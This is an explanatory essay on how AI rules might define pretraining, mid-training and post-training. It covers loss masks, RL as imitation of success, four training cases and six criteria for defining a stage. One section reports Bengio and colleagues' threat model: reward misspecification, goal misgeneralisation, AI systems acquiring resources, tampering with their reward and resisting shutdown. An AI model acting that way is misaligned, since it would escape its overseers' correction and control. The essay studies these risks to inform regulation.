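# Why the boundary between pretraining, mid-training and post-training resists regulatory definition

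## How language models are trained, and why some rules single out one stage

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in several stages. The first and usually the largest, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text. Later stages, together called post-training, shape how the model responds to questions and tasks. Some proposals for governing AI restrict one of these stages, or a technique associated with it, in the hope of getting systems that answer questions but do not act on their own. Such rules need a boundary between the stages, which current training practice has made hard to draw.

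A law could forbid reinforcement learning (RL) on agent tasks. In RL, a model attempts a task, a check scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. An agent task is one that the model carries out through a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer. *T1* (2026) describes a model trained with RL on tasks in a computer's text terminal, so such a law would prohibit training it. In the benchmarks for this kind of work, a single task may involve searching hundreds of saved versions of a program for the change that broke it, repairing the fault, rebuilding the program and proving that the repair works. An automatic checker then decides whether the attempt succeeded.

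Now suppose that another developer never runs RL. It obtains several million records of agents doing such tasks, converts them to plain text and mixes them into the pretraining corpus. This developer has complied with the law as written. Whether it has also produced the kind of system the drafters wanted to prevent depends on how much a model learns from such records, which the law does not address and only experiments can show.

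### Tokens, predictions and rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words and parts of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining the developer compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) so that the actual token would have been a little more probable. The quantity that this process pushes down is an average error, the loss:

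L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token based on all the tokens before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The formula is the same whatever the text is about, whether it is a sonnet or a log of an agent's actions.

Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science. It produces the base model, which continues text. Given a question, the base model may answer it or add more questions like it, because lists of questions also occur on the web. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the base model on example responses. The formula is the same as in pretraining, except that developers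 usually count only the tokens of the response.

RL departs further from pretraining, since the text no longer comes from outside. The model generates an attempt, τ, and a check assigns it a reward, R(τ). In the simplest version of the method, each update moves the weights in the direction

R(τ) · ∇ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the probability of the tokens that the model itself produced, and ∇ marks the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the update amounts to next-token training on the model's own successful attempts. Practical methods do more than this. They also make worse-than-average attempts less likely, and they repeat the loop many times, so that the model keeps practising at the edge of what it can do. But a successful attempt is also a piece of text, and a developer can save it and train another model on it.

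Such a record is called an agent trajectory. It contains the agent's reasoning, its actions (mostly tool calls, which are requests to other software) and the results of those actions. Here is an invented example in which the task is to repair a calendar program that fails a test.

| Step | Reasoning | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out which test fails. | Run the tests | 11 pass; the test for the year 1900 fails |
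| 2 | 1900 was not a leap year, so the rule for centuries may be missing. | Open the calendar file | The function accepts every year divisible by 4 |
| 3 | Exclude years divisible by 100, unless 400 also divides them. | Edit the function | File saved |
| 4 | Check the repair. | Run the tests again | All 12 pass |

In RL, the model itself would have produced the reasoning and actions, and the passing tests would have supplied the reward. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the same table's few hundred tokens, including the test output, and receives no reward. In practice, agent training combines imitation with reward. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as the typical warm-up before RL on long tasks, and a ban on RL alone would still allow that fine-tuning.

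### The two-stage picture and the word "mid-training"

For years people in the field explained training by saying that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and its behaviour from post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists the two as the first and second stages. Pretraining gives the model a broad base of information, and post-training refines this base model for a particular use. Pretraining also used most of the computing power, while post-training required a great deal of human labour. A legal definition could have relied on this division, because the base model was an obvious handover point and most of what made a model behave as an assistant, let alone an agent, came after it. The same report adds, however, that the steps of development often overlap in practice and that different developers sometimes carry out different steps.

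An early public use of the word "mid-training" came in April 2024, when OpenAI offered corporate customers models built with "novel mid-training and post-training techniques" in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). Its example was a case-law model for Harvey, a legal software company, for which OpenAI added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of material and modified every step of the training. The announcement did not define "mid-training", and a reader opened a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Blog post of April2024*, to ask what the term meant and whether it referred to one fine-tuning on top of another.

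IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* traces mid-training to 2024, "though it wasn't always called that". Some developers had added a "cool-down" at the end of pretraining so that the model could handle longer inputs, and others had added a step with high-quality material on particular subjects. Developers then used the term "mid-training" for several practices. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's phi-3.5 team used it for adding multilingual and long-document data, while for 01.AI's Yi-Lightning it meant a transitional stage with a controlled shift in the data. In OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, it involved a falling learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and a new mix of data.

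By 2026 mid-training had become ordinary. According to the conference slides for the 2025 paper *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, most frontier models now have a mid-training stage. It can use very little data compared with pretraining. IBM's researchers used 27 billion tokens in their mid-training experiments, less than 0.2 per cent of the 15 trillion or more that pretraining can use. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, lists three stages that now commonly come between pretraining and post-training: continued pretraining on a specialised subject, mid-training, and a separate stage for long inputs. Wolfe calls the boundary between the first two "somewhat blurry", since both usually still train the model to predict the next token of a large body of text.

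The data used in mid-training creates a problem for rule-makers. Mid-training keeps the objective of pretraining, but Tu and colleagues list its ingredients as including question-and-answer pairs, instructions like those developers use in post-training, and instructions for agent workflows. The developer in the imagined case would be doing something fairly ordinary.

### Why restrict agentic training at all

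Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of the motive in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They fear that people will lose control of AI systems that pursue their own goals. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others), and argue that a system needs all three to be dangerous in this way. Removing one should therefore remove most of the risk. Intelligence makes the system useful, so they propose to keep it, eliminate goal-directedness and minimise affordances. In the resulting "Scientist AI", one component would generate theories that explain the observed data, and another would use those theories to compute the probability that an answer to a question is true. The system could help scientists, or monitor agents and block any action whose estimated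 risk was too high.

Bengio and colleagues object to RL first because it searches for whatever behaviour collects the most reward, and the reward only approximates what the developer wants. A more capable search finds more of the cases where the two differ. Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal. In one experiment they describe, an agent in a video game earned its reward only by collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Some intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and not being switched off, serve nearly any goal a system might acquire. In the most extreme case in the argument, a system understands its own training well enough to seize the mechanism that issues the reward, and then has a reason to stop people from switching it off. This last step is theoretical, although Bengio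 and colleagues point to weak forms of such tampering in scenarios that experimenters had engineered.

The worry is greater for long tasks. A model can earn a reward for a one-line answer by matching a pattern, but a task with hundreds of steps requires it to set intermediate goals, keep to them and get round obstacles, so the reward favours those habits. Researchers in the field want these habits, and *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes agentic RL as emphasising autonomous agents capable of goal-setting and long-term planning. Bengio and colleagues expect any scheme for taking control from humanity to be complex and long, which makes long-term planning an especially dangerous skill to train. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed barring developers from building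 sufficiently capable long-term planning agents.

One passage in Bengio and colleagues strongly supports drawing a line between pretraining and what follows. They write that a model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, and that it typically becomes so through instruction tuning and RL from human feedback. On that view, a developer who stops at the base model has a tool that does not pursue goals. But the paper also gives two reasons against that conclusion. Ordinary software can write a goal into a base model's input and carry out the output as actions, and the model will then produce what a person with that goal would presumably have written. Human text is also full of people pursuing goals, including self-preservation, so a model that imitates it learns some of that behavior. The long-term plan for Scientist AI therefore drops both imitation and RL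 and trains from scratch on a different objective.

Agent trajectories in the corpus make the concern about imitation worse because they show the pursuit of a goal throughout, while a novel shows its characters wanting things only now and then.

Other writers put the line elsewhere. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post from the time of OpenAI's o3 model, expresses the hope that laboratories will keep to "pure language modeling", but accepts fine-tuning and even RL from human feedback as long as they do not dramatically raise capabilities. That boundary falls within post-training, and it depends on effects that a developer can learn only by measuring. *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* attributes most of the extinction risk from AI to agentic systems, but objects to calling whatever RL produces an "agent", because the name assumes an answer to the empirical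 question of which training procedures yield agents. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to assuming that a base model is only a tool because it was trained without RL.

### Method, data or capability

The imagined law aims at a training method. A developer who feeds trajectories into pretraining uses a different method and is in the clear.

Legislators could instead regulate by type of data and forbid training on agent trajectories at any stage. That rule would cover the developer, but legislators would have to define "trajectory". The calendar repair above clearly qualifies. A blog post in which a programmer explains, command by command, how she found the same fault is a harder case, and programmers have been publishing such posts for decades.

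The law could instead target a capability and test the finished system, however it was trained. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring a system's agency from its internal activations, based on how rigidly it holds preferences, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Regulators could then set limits. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the proposal still needs empirical validation. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) names another measure in its title. Such rules need a reliable measurement, and if the test comes only at the end, a system that exceeds the limit will already exist when anyone finds out.

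A rule that refers to "post-training" or "fine-tuning" uses the stage as a proxy for a method, a kind of data or a capability, without specifying which. A minimum driving age is a similar proxy for maturity, and it works as long as age and maturity roughly correspond. Under the two-stage picture, the stage was a fair proxy for all three, because RL, example trajectories and the skill of acting over many steps mostly came after the base model. Since then, agentic data has moved into mid-training, and RL can also take place before post-training. *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, proposes an RL stage between pretraining and post-training. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* points out that the distinction between training a model and running it also blurs for agents that keep learning in use. A drafter who writes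 "post-training" today has to define the term, because a developer can comply with one reading and break another.

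## Six ways to define a training stage

Anyone drafting a rule on where post-training begins has to know where mid-training ends, and researchers have published several definitions of mid-training. Tu and colleagues define it by several features. Mid-training keeps the next-token objective, uses a curated blend with more specialised material, retains some of the general corpus so that the model does not forget what it learned, and continues from the learning rate at the end of pretraining. They say continual pretraining is done without regard to the state of the original run and without trying to preserve the old data mix. They concede that current usage leaves the concept of mid-training "theoretically nebulous".

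*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* takes a sparer approach. It treats training as a sequence of datasets and objectives:

(D₀, J₀), (D₁, J₁), …, (D_N, J_N)

Each stretch of training i has a dataset Dᵢ and an objective Jᵢ, and starts from the weights that the previous stretch produced. Mid-training is any stretch between pretraining and post-training. The paper offers this as a working definition because the term has no standard one. The mid-training dataset is typically smaller than the pretraining corpus and larger than the post-training set. Continual pretraining is the limiting case with no general data.

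The notation gives a drafter little to work with, because a training run has only datasets, objectives and an order. People add the labels "pre", "mid" and "post". The notation also doesn't specify how large a change in the data has to be before a new pair begins. If a developer raises the share of code from 10 to 40 per cent over a month, one percentage point a day, the month could be counted as one stage or as thirty.

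*OctoThinker* (2025) places mid-training between pretraining and post-training in computing power and data, and lists its aims. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025) organise their survey, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, around the data, the learning rate and the extension of the model to longer inputs. These definitions and the way developers talk suggest six criteria that a law could use: order in time, type of data, objective, scale and learning-rate schedule, who does the training, and purpose.

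### Four cases to test them on

The criteria agree on an old-fashioned training run. These four cases are harder.

- Case A puts instructions into pretraining from the start. Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Pre-Training*, had a language model write questions and answers about 40 million web texts. The resulting 200 million pairs, of about 50 tokens each, supplied some 10 billion tokens for training runs of 100 billion. Everything else followed ordinary pretraining.
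- Case B is a long continual run on agentic data. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, took a finished Qwen3 base model and trained it on about 300 billion tokens before any fine-tuning: some 200 billion of agent data and reasoning text, then 100 billion of more carefully selected agent data with longer inputs. A more recent recipe, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), uses 100 billion tokens.
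- Case C runs RL before any fine-tuning. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a small model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints (copies of the weights) along the way, and applied RL on mathematics problems directly to those copies.
- Case D involves a second company. Cursor, which makes a code editor, took Kimi K2.5, a model that Moonshot AI had released, and continued its pretraining on a large, mostly code dataset before running RL on coding tasks, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

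In Case C, RL after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining raised the share of grade-school problems that the model solved at the first attempt from about 2 to about 18 per cent. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did as well as the usual fine-tuning followed by RL. The gains were weaker on competition problems, and some runs at the earliest checkpoints failed to improve. So a developer needs some pretraining before RL, but far less than the usual order suggests.

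### Order in time

Under the simplest rule, training is pretraining until a base model exists and post-training afterwards. All of Case A, including its instructions, is then pretraining.

Which stage the agentic run in case B belongs to depends on when the base model came into existence. Su and colleagues started from one base model, but they also describe the model their run produced as a foundation model, ready for others to fine-tune. If the base model is whatever the developer hands over to its post-training team, the developer can move the boundary by handing the model over 300 billion tokens later.

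Early RL can be placed at two points in time. The checkpoint had seen 4 billion of a planned 50 billion tokens, which places the RL near the start of pretraining. But the copy that received RL never trained on the remaining 46 billion, so its pretraining was over. Cursor's training raises a similar difficulty, since we can count from the start of Moonshot's work or from when Cursor downloads the weights.

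### Type of data

Post-training was once the only stage that used documents such as worked answers, dialogues and records of tool use. A rule could define post-training as training on these documents, wherever they appear. It would then cover nearly all of case B, as well as the instruction pairs in case A, although those pairs make up only a tenth of the tokens.

But this definition would also cover much other training. The pretraining corpus that Bansal and colleagues used in case C already included FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions, and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Researchers disagree about what mid-training data normally contains. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* describes it as unlabelled pretraining text, whereas Tu and colleagues count instructions as a normal part of it. They also cite evidence that a share of instructions as small as 1 per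 cent reduces the instruction tuning a model needs later. A threshold low enough to include an amount known to matter would therefore also cover much ordinary pretraining.

A document can also move between stages. Su and colleagues built their pretraining corpus partly from trajectories discarded from post-training datasets. A rule can still prohibit a particular document, but it then regulates data at every stage and doesn't need the term "post-training".

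### The objective, and what the mask does

Lawyers may expect firmer ground in the mathematics. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is again the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, and mₜ is the mask, a number that says whether token t counts. In pretraining, mₜ is 1 everywhere. In fine-tuning it is 1 for the tokens of the response and 0 for the prompt, which the model reads without learning to produce it. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes its fine-tuning loss in exactly this way. Developers usually divide the sum by the number of tokens that count, which changes the size of an update but leaves its direction alone.

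Take an agent trajectory of 1,000 tokens, and ignore the short task description at the top. The agent wrote 400 of the tokens, and its tools returned the other 600 as output. Suppose that the model's average loss is 0.5 on the agent's tokens and 1.5 on the tool output, which is harder to guess. Pretraining counts everything:

(400 × 0.5 + 600 × 1.5) / 1,000 = 1.1

Fine-tuning conventionally masks the tool output, so the average is (400 × 0.5) / 400 = 0.5. The averages differ, but both sums include the 400 terms that train the model to predict what an agent does next. Each of these terms has a weight of 1/1,000 in pretraining and 1/400 in fine-tuning. A learning rate 2.5 times as high in pretraining would make up the difference.

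The other 600 terms might in principle interfere with learning to act. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Mask the Environment*, using 50,000 trajectories from a computer terminal in which tool output made up about 45 per cent of the tokens. They gave the tool output a weight λ in the loss and trained one copy of a model with λ = 0, the usual fine-tuning, and another with λ = 1, which masks only the prompt and so comes close to the pretraining loss. They note that the difference in the software is "only a label-mask change".

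The two copies performed similarly before RL. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, the models with 4 billion parameters solved 4.5 per cent of tasks at the first attempt with the usual mask and 4.4 per cent without it. The models with 8 billion parameters solved 9.2 and 7.9 per cent. Differences appeared after both copies had gone through the same RL. The smaller model then solved 7.2 per cent of tasks if it had also learned from tool output, and 5.6 per cent if it had not. Learning from tool output made the larger model slightly worse with one attempt but better with sixteen. Zhang and colleagues also found that the two groups of terms soon change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so learning to predict tool output does little to undo learning to act.

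This is good evidence that a legal boundary between training stages should not depend on the mask. The evidence is weaker for pretraining itself, where the trajectories would also be mixed with trillions of tokens of other text.

Practitioners do have reasons for masking. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, calls for masking every token that the model did not write, in fine-tuning as well as in RL. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that RL becomes unstable without the mask, because unexpected tool output causes sudden, very large updates. The advice makes sense for RL, where penalizing a failed attempt would otherwise teach the model that the tool's real output was improbable, but the results of Zhang and colleagues count against it for fine-tuning.

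The mask can also take values between 0 and 1. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) describes fine-tuning that includes the instructions in the loss, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that a low to moderate weight on the prompt worked best. With λ = 0.5 in the example above, the tool output would count as 300 tokens out of 700. A statute that defined fine-tuning by its mask would have to separate it from pretraining at a mathematically arbitrary value of λ.

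By this criterion, cases A and B are entirely pretraining. Case D is mostly pretraining, but what Cursor calls "continued pretraining" ends with a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

### Reinforcement learning as imitation of success

RL seems easier to separate. Yet its simplest form, with a reward R(τ) of 1 for a successful attempt τ and 0 for a failure, amounts to training on the model's own successes, and the match with fine-tuning can be made exact. Let ρ be the model's success rate on a task. The direction that raises it fastest is

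∇ρ = E[R(τ) · ∇ log p(τ)]

where E stands for the average over the model's own attempts. In log p(τ) only the agent's tokens matter, since the weights of the model do not determine what a tool returns. The mask is therefore the same as in agent fine-tuning. Failures have a reward of 0 and drop out of the average, which leaves

∇ρ = ρ · E[∇ log p(τ) | success]

Fine-tuning on the successful attempts moves the weights along E[∇ log p(τ) | success]. The direction is the same, and the step length differs only by the factor ρ. Russo (2026) proves the equality as a lemma in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*.

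Suppose the model makes 20 attempts at a task and 5 succeed. RL adds up the gradients of the 5 successes and divides by 20, while fine-tuning on those successes divides the same sum by 5. The fine-tuning step is four times as long, so with a quarter of the learning rate, fine-tuning would make the same change to every weight as RL.

The equivalence lasts for one update, because the 5 saved attempts then come from an older version of the model. RL discards them and makes 20 new attempts, while fine-tuning keeps using the old ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats ordinary fine-tuning as the special case in which every example has a reward of 1 and the source of examples never changes.

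Russo gives an example of how much this can matter. A model chooses at random between two options, one of which succeeds 49.5 per cent of the time and the other 50.5 per cent. If it learns to imitate its successes, it will choose the better option 50.5 per cent of the time, which closes only 1 per cent of the gap to always choosing it. Further training on the same successes would not improve the model, but fresh attempts would allow more rounds, each starting from a slightly better model.

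A second difference is that most practical methods subtract a baseline from the reward, usually the average reward, which here is 0.25. Each success then has a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25, so the update also makes the 15 failed attempts less likely. Over a very large number of attempts, a fixed baseline only reduces noise and doesn't change the average direction of the update. In a batch of 20, though, the failures contribute information that fine-tuning on successes discards. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) splits RL into a part that resembles fine-tuning and a part that makes wrong answers less probable. Fine-tuning has, in effect, a baseline of zero, as *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts it, and gives every example full weight however well the model already does on the question.

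Both features are lost when a developer saves one model's successful trajectories and puts them into another model's corpus. The attempts are no longer fresh, and there is no negative signal. If the developer also includes the failures, next-token training makes them more likely.

A drafter could build a definition on these differences, but would have to decide how recent the model's attempts must be. Developers can collect new ones after every update, after a thousand updates or once a year. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a method in the middle ground in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*. They began with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. They removed its penalty for straying from the original model and its rescaling of rewards, and rewarded only answers that were both correct and short. The resulting method,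 which they call on-policy supervised fine-tuning, fine-tunes the model on its own recent answers that meet both criteria. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it cut the average response from 10,178 tokens to 2,186 with little change in accuracy, a better trade-off than those of the more elaborate RL methods in their comparison. They attribute this mainly to the fresh data.

This method might escape a ban on "reinforcement learning" because of its name, but a ban on training a model on its own recent attempts, selected by outcome, would include it. The longer wording is better law, although it doesn't cover training on another model's attempts.

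### RL in the earlier stages

Even a good definition of RL would not identify a training stage, because researchers have started to use RL on pretraining text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) have a model read the beginning of a text, reason in writing about what comes next, and then predict it. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The answers come from the corpus, as in pretraining, but the model is updated with RL. The trained model correctly predicted 23.75 per cent of the hardest tokens in their test, compared with 20.43 per cent for the model they started from.

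That starting model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to follow instructions and to reason at length. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* therefore argues that the method belongs to mid-training, despite its name. But its own experiments begin with the same model and with Qwen3-14B, both of which had been through post-training. So both papers apply their methods after post-training, though one calls this "pretraining" and the other "mid-training". Both describe methods for very large corpora but test them on little more than 4,000 mathematics problems or examples. The results show that the methods can work, but give less evidence of how they would behave at full size.

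*Reinforcement Mid-Training* applies RL to selected tokens and next-token prediction to the rest, then adds the two losses, with the next-token loss multiplied by 0.1. Removing next-token prediction lowered the average accuracy of the Qwen3 version from 59.1 to 42.4 per cent. Bansal and colleagues averaged the updates from RL and fine-tuning within a single step. This beat their other recipes when the model had 32 attempts at a problem and the fine-tuning had one worked solution for each. A rule that assigns stages by objective would have to put the same update into two stages.

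*RLP* (2025) likewise applies RL to base models and to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. A rule about RL is still possible. Whether a developer ran RL is a clearer question than most in this section, and in case C the answer is plainly yes. But the rule would have to apply from the first token of training.

### Scale and learning-rate schedule

Size used to be a reliable way to tell training stages apart. Pretraining was enormous and fine-tuning was small. Mid-training now falls between them, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its typical size as 100 to 500 billion tokens. But a fixed token threshold would misclassify stages in the test cases, because the agentic run in case B is three times as long as the pretraining in case A and six times as long as that in case C.

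A relative threshold works better than an absolute one. For example, 300 billion tokens are 2 per cent of a 15-trillion-token pretraining corpus. But this requires a pretraining total, which for Cursor depends on whether Moonshot's tokens count. Tokens used in early RL are also hard to count, because the model generates its training text as it goes and may produce many attempts that contribute nothing to an update. And although mid-training usually uses fewer tokens than pretraining, it doesn't always. In one run in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, the specialised mixture enters after 12.6 billion of 128 billion tokens, which makes the mid-training about nine times as long as the pretraining before it.

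A training stage could also be defined by the learning rate. *ReMiT* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the rate stays on a plateau during pretraining and drops to nearly zero in mid-training, as better data comes in. An inspector could see that drop on a chart. Many runs have no plateau, though. Bansal and colleagues used a cosine schedule, under which the rate declines smoothly over the whole run, so no day stands out as the start of the decay. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a benefit from leaving the decay out.

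The level of the learning rate also follows convention more than necessity. Pretraining in case C peaked at 0.0004, while Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned at 0.00001 and ran RL at 0.000001. The rate falls from stage to stage in these examples, but *RLP* continued ordinary next-token training at a maximum of 0.000001, the same rate it used for RL. Developers choose these settings for performance, and would choose them partly for legal effect if a boundary depended on them.

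### Who trains, and why

Wolfe observes that the difference between continual pretraining and mid-training often depends on who does the work. People tend to call it continual pretraining when a team takes over another organisation's model, and mid-training when the original developer planned the stage from the start. By that usage, Cursor did continual pretraining. If Moonshot had trained the same weights on the same code before releasing them, that would have been called mid-training, even though the resulting model would have been the same.

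Case B is less clear because Alibaba also makes the Qwen models. Whether the agentic run crossed from one developer to another depends on whether one counts teams or companies. Lawmakers have to settle such questions anyway to specify who must file a report or is responsible for harm. The trainer's identity is a sensible basis for assigning duties, but it gives no information about what a model has learned.

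Defining a stage by its purpose comes closest to what the drafters care about. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines mid-training by its aim, which is to prepare a model for RL by instilling habits such as checking results and dividing a problem into parts. Cursor gives the same reason for its continued pretraining, and Su and colleagues say they want a base model already disposed to act as an agent. A rule against training "for the purpose of producing an agent" would cover cases B and D without referring to masks or token counts. It would probably not cover case A, where the aim was a better general model, or case C, where the aim was skill at mathematics.

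However, purposes overlap. The Composer 2 report also says, in a passage that Wolfe quotes, that the stage should improve the model's basic knowledge of coding. Both statements can be true, since training on the same code helps a model explain code to a programmer and edit files by itself as an agent. Courts routinely infer purpose from documents and conduct, so the criterion is workable, but it would depend on a developer's internal plans. Developers had no legal reason to be guarded when they wrote these papers, but they would draft those plans with the rule in mind.

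The table shows which stage each case falls into under each criterion. The 300-billion-token agentic run, which a stage-based rule on agents most needs to classify, can fall into any of the three stages depending on the criterion.

| Criterion | A: instructions in pretraining | B: continual run on agentic data | C: RL before fine-tuning | D: second company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in time | Pretraining | Mid-training, unless the base model is defined as its product | Pretraining by the planned run; post-training for the copy that received RL | Depends on whether the count restarts |
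| Type of data | One tenth resembles post-training | Post-training | Post-training | Mostly pretraining, with some fine-tuning data |
| Objective | Pretraining | Pretraining | RL | Pretraining, then fine-tuning, then RL |
| Scale and schedule | Pretraining | Mid-training, by relative size | Unclear, because the model generates the text | Depends on whether the first company's tokens count |
| Who trains | Pretraining | Mid-training if Alibaba counts as one developer; otherwise continual pretraining | No answer, because one team did everything | Continual pretraining |
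| Purpose | Pretraining | Mid-training, as preparation for agent training | Post-training, for skill at mathematics | Mid-training, as preparation for RL |

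## Instruction data and synthetic textbooks in pretraining

The instruction pairs in case A were a response to a shortage of training examples. By 2024 researchers knew that fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions made it better at tasks it had never seen, but they had far too few such examples to fill a pretraining corpus. Cheng and colleagues trained a model to produce them from ordinary web pages. A year earlier, Microsoft researchers had pretrained a small model partly on programming textbooks written by another language model. Open training recipes from 2025 and 2026 use both ideas so extensively that it is much less clear what "base model" means.

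### From web page to worked example

Cheng and colleagues built their synthesizer by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used existing datasets in which each passage comes with tasks about it, such as reading-comprehension questions, and trained the model to write the tasks and answers when given the passage. The synthesizer could then generate about five task-answer pairs for any web page.

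Suppose a page on beekeeping mentions that worker bees live for six weeks in summer and several months in winter. The synthesizer might add a question and answer about which workers live longer, and a second task of judging whether the page supports the claim that all workers die in autumn. The page and its pairs enter the corpus together. In a second round, the synthesizer also received the pages and pairs from the first and continued in the same pattern, so one training document could contain several worked examples of the same kind of task.

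Cheng and colleagues used the same kind of document for fine-tuning and pretraining, but with different loss masks. They excluded the passages from the loss when fine-tuning the synthesizer, and computed the loss on every token when pretraining new models on its output.

Cheng and colleagues compared three corpora of equal length. The first was plain web text. The second added the small collection used to fine-tune the synthesizer, to check whether that alone explained any gain, and the third also included the new pairs. Models with 500 million parameters averaged 45.1, 44.4 and 46.6 per cent respectively over nine benchmarks. With 1.3 billion parameters, the average rose from 48.6 per cent on plain web text to 49.7 with the pairs. These gains are modest. The smaller model also improved faster in later instruction tuning if its pretraining data had included instructions, and Cheng and colleagues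 suggest that such models need fewer fine-tuning steps.

The effect was larger in continual pretraining, where they took Meta's finished Llama3-8B and converted every document in a biomedical and a financial corpus. The model averaged 53.6 on biomedical tasks before this training, 58.4 after training on the original abstracts, and 61.3 after training on the abstracts with pairs. In finance the corresponding averages were 70.1, 72.0 and 74.7, and the last exceeded the much larger Llama3-70B's 71.9.

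The control run, labelled "vanilla", also included general instruction data, because earlier work had found that it helped the model respond to prompts. When Cheng and colleagues removed the biomedical and financial documents and kept only the general instructions, the averages were 58.6 and 73.3, slightly better than the control. So in 2024 even the baseline for continual pretraining contained fine-tuning data, which may have produced much of the baseline's improvement.

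### Textbooks by GPT-3.5

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Textbooks Are All You Need* that ordinary code makes poor teaching material because many files depend on other files or do little more than set constants. They had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 samples of Python code for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and used it to cut a collection of 35 billion tokens to about 6 billion. They also had GPT-3.5 write just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks, varying the topic and intended reader to keep the books from coming out alike.

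Their model, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about eight passes through this material. At that point it solved 29 per cent of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Fine-tuning on 180 million tokens of exercises, also written by GPT-3.5, raised the score to 50.6 per cent. StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, scored 40.8 per cent with a specially written prompt.

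Both steps used the next-token loss. The researchers called the second step fine-tuning because it came later and used less data and a lower learning rate. It also improved skills that the exercises did not cover, such as using certain graphics libraries and answering in a chat format that had appeared only in the pretraining data. Testing only the base model would have underestimated what it had learned in pretraining.

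Such high scores from so small a model raised the suspicion of contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in the training text. GPT-3.5 could have included problems like HumanEval's in the exercises without being asked. Gunasekar and colleagues first searched for shared runs of 13 words and found four matches, all accidental. Because an exercise can reword a problem, they then compared the meaning and structure of the code, deleted up to 354,000 of the 879,500 exercises, and retrained. The new model still solved 45.1 per cent of HumanEval, compared with 41.5 per cent for StarCoder by their own measurement.

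But in their results, phi-1's whole lead over StarCoder came from HumanEval problems that resembled its exercises. By the broadest measure of similarity, 48 problems had no close match among the exercises, and on those phi-1 solved 29.2 per cent and StarCoder 31.2. Training on similar exercises is legitimate, but it makes the claim narrower. On 50 unusual problems from a team with no access to the exercises, GPT-4 graded phi-1 at 52 per cent and StarCoder at 51, which is still impressive because StarCoder is twelve times larger. Outsiders could not investigate much further because Microsoft withheld some details of how it generated the text.

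The next report, *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), added about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like material on general subjects. The 6 billion tokens of filtered code were the only training data that a model had not written. The resulting model, phi-1.5, again had 1.3 billion parameters and solved 34.1 per cent of HumanEval. A model of the same size trained only on filtered web data solved 17.2 per cent, and one trained on both web and synthetic text solved 41.4 per cent.

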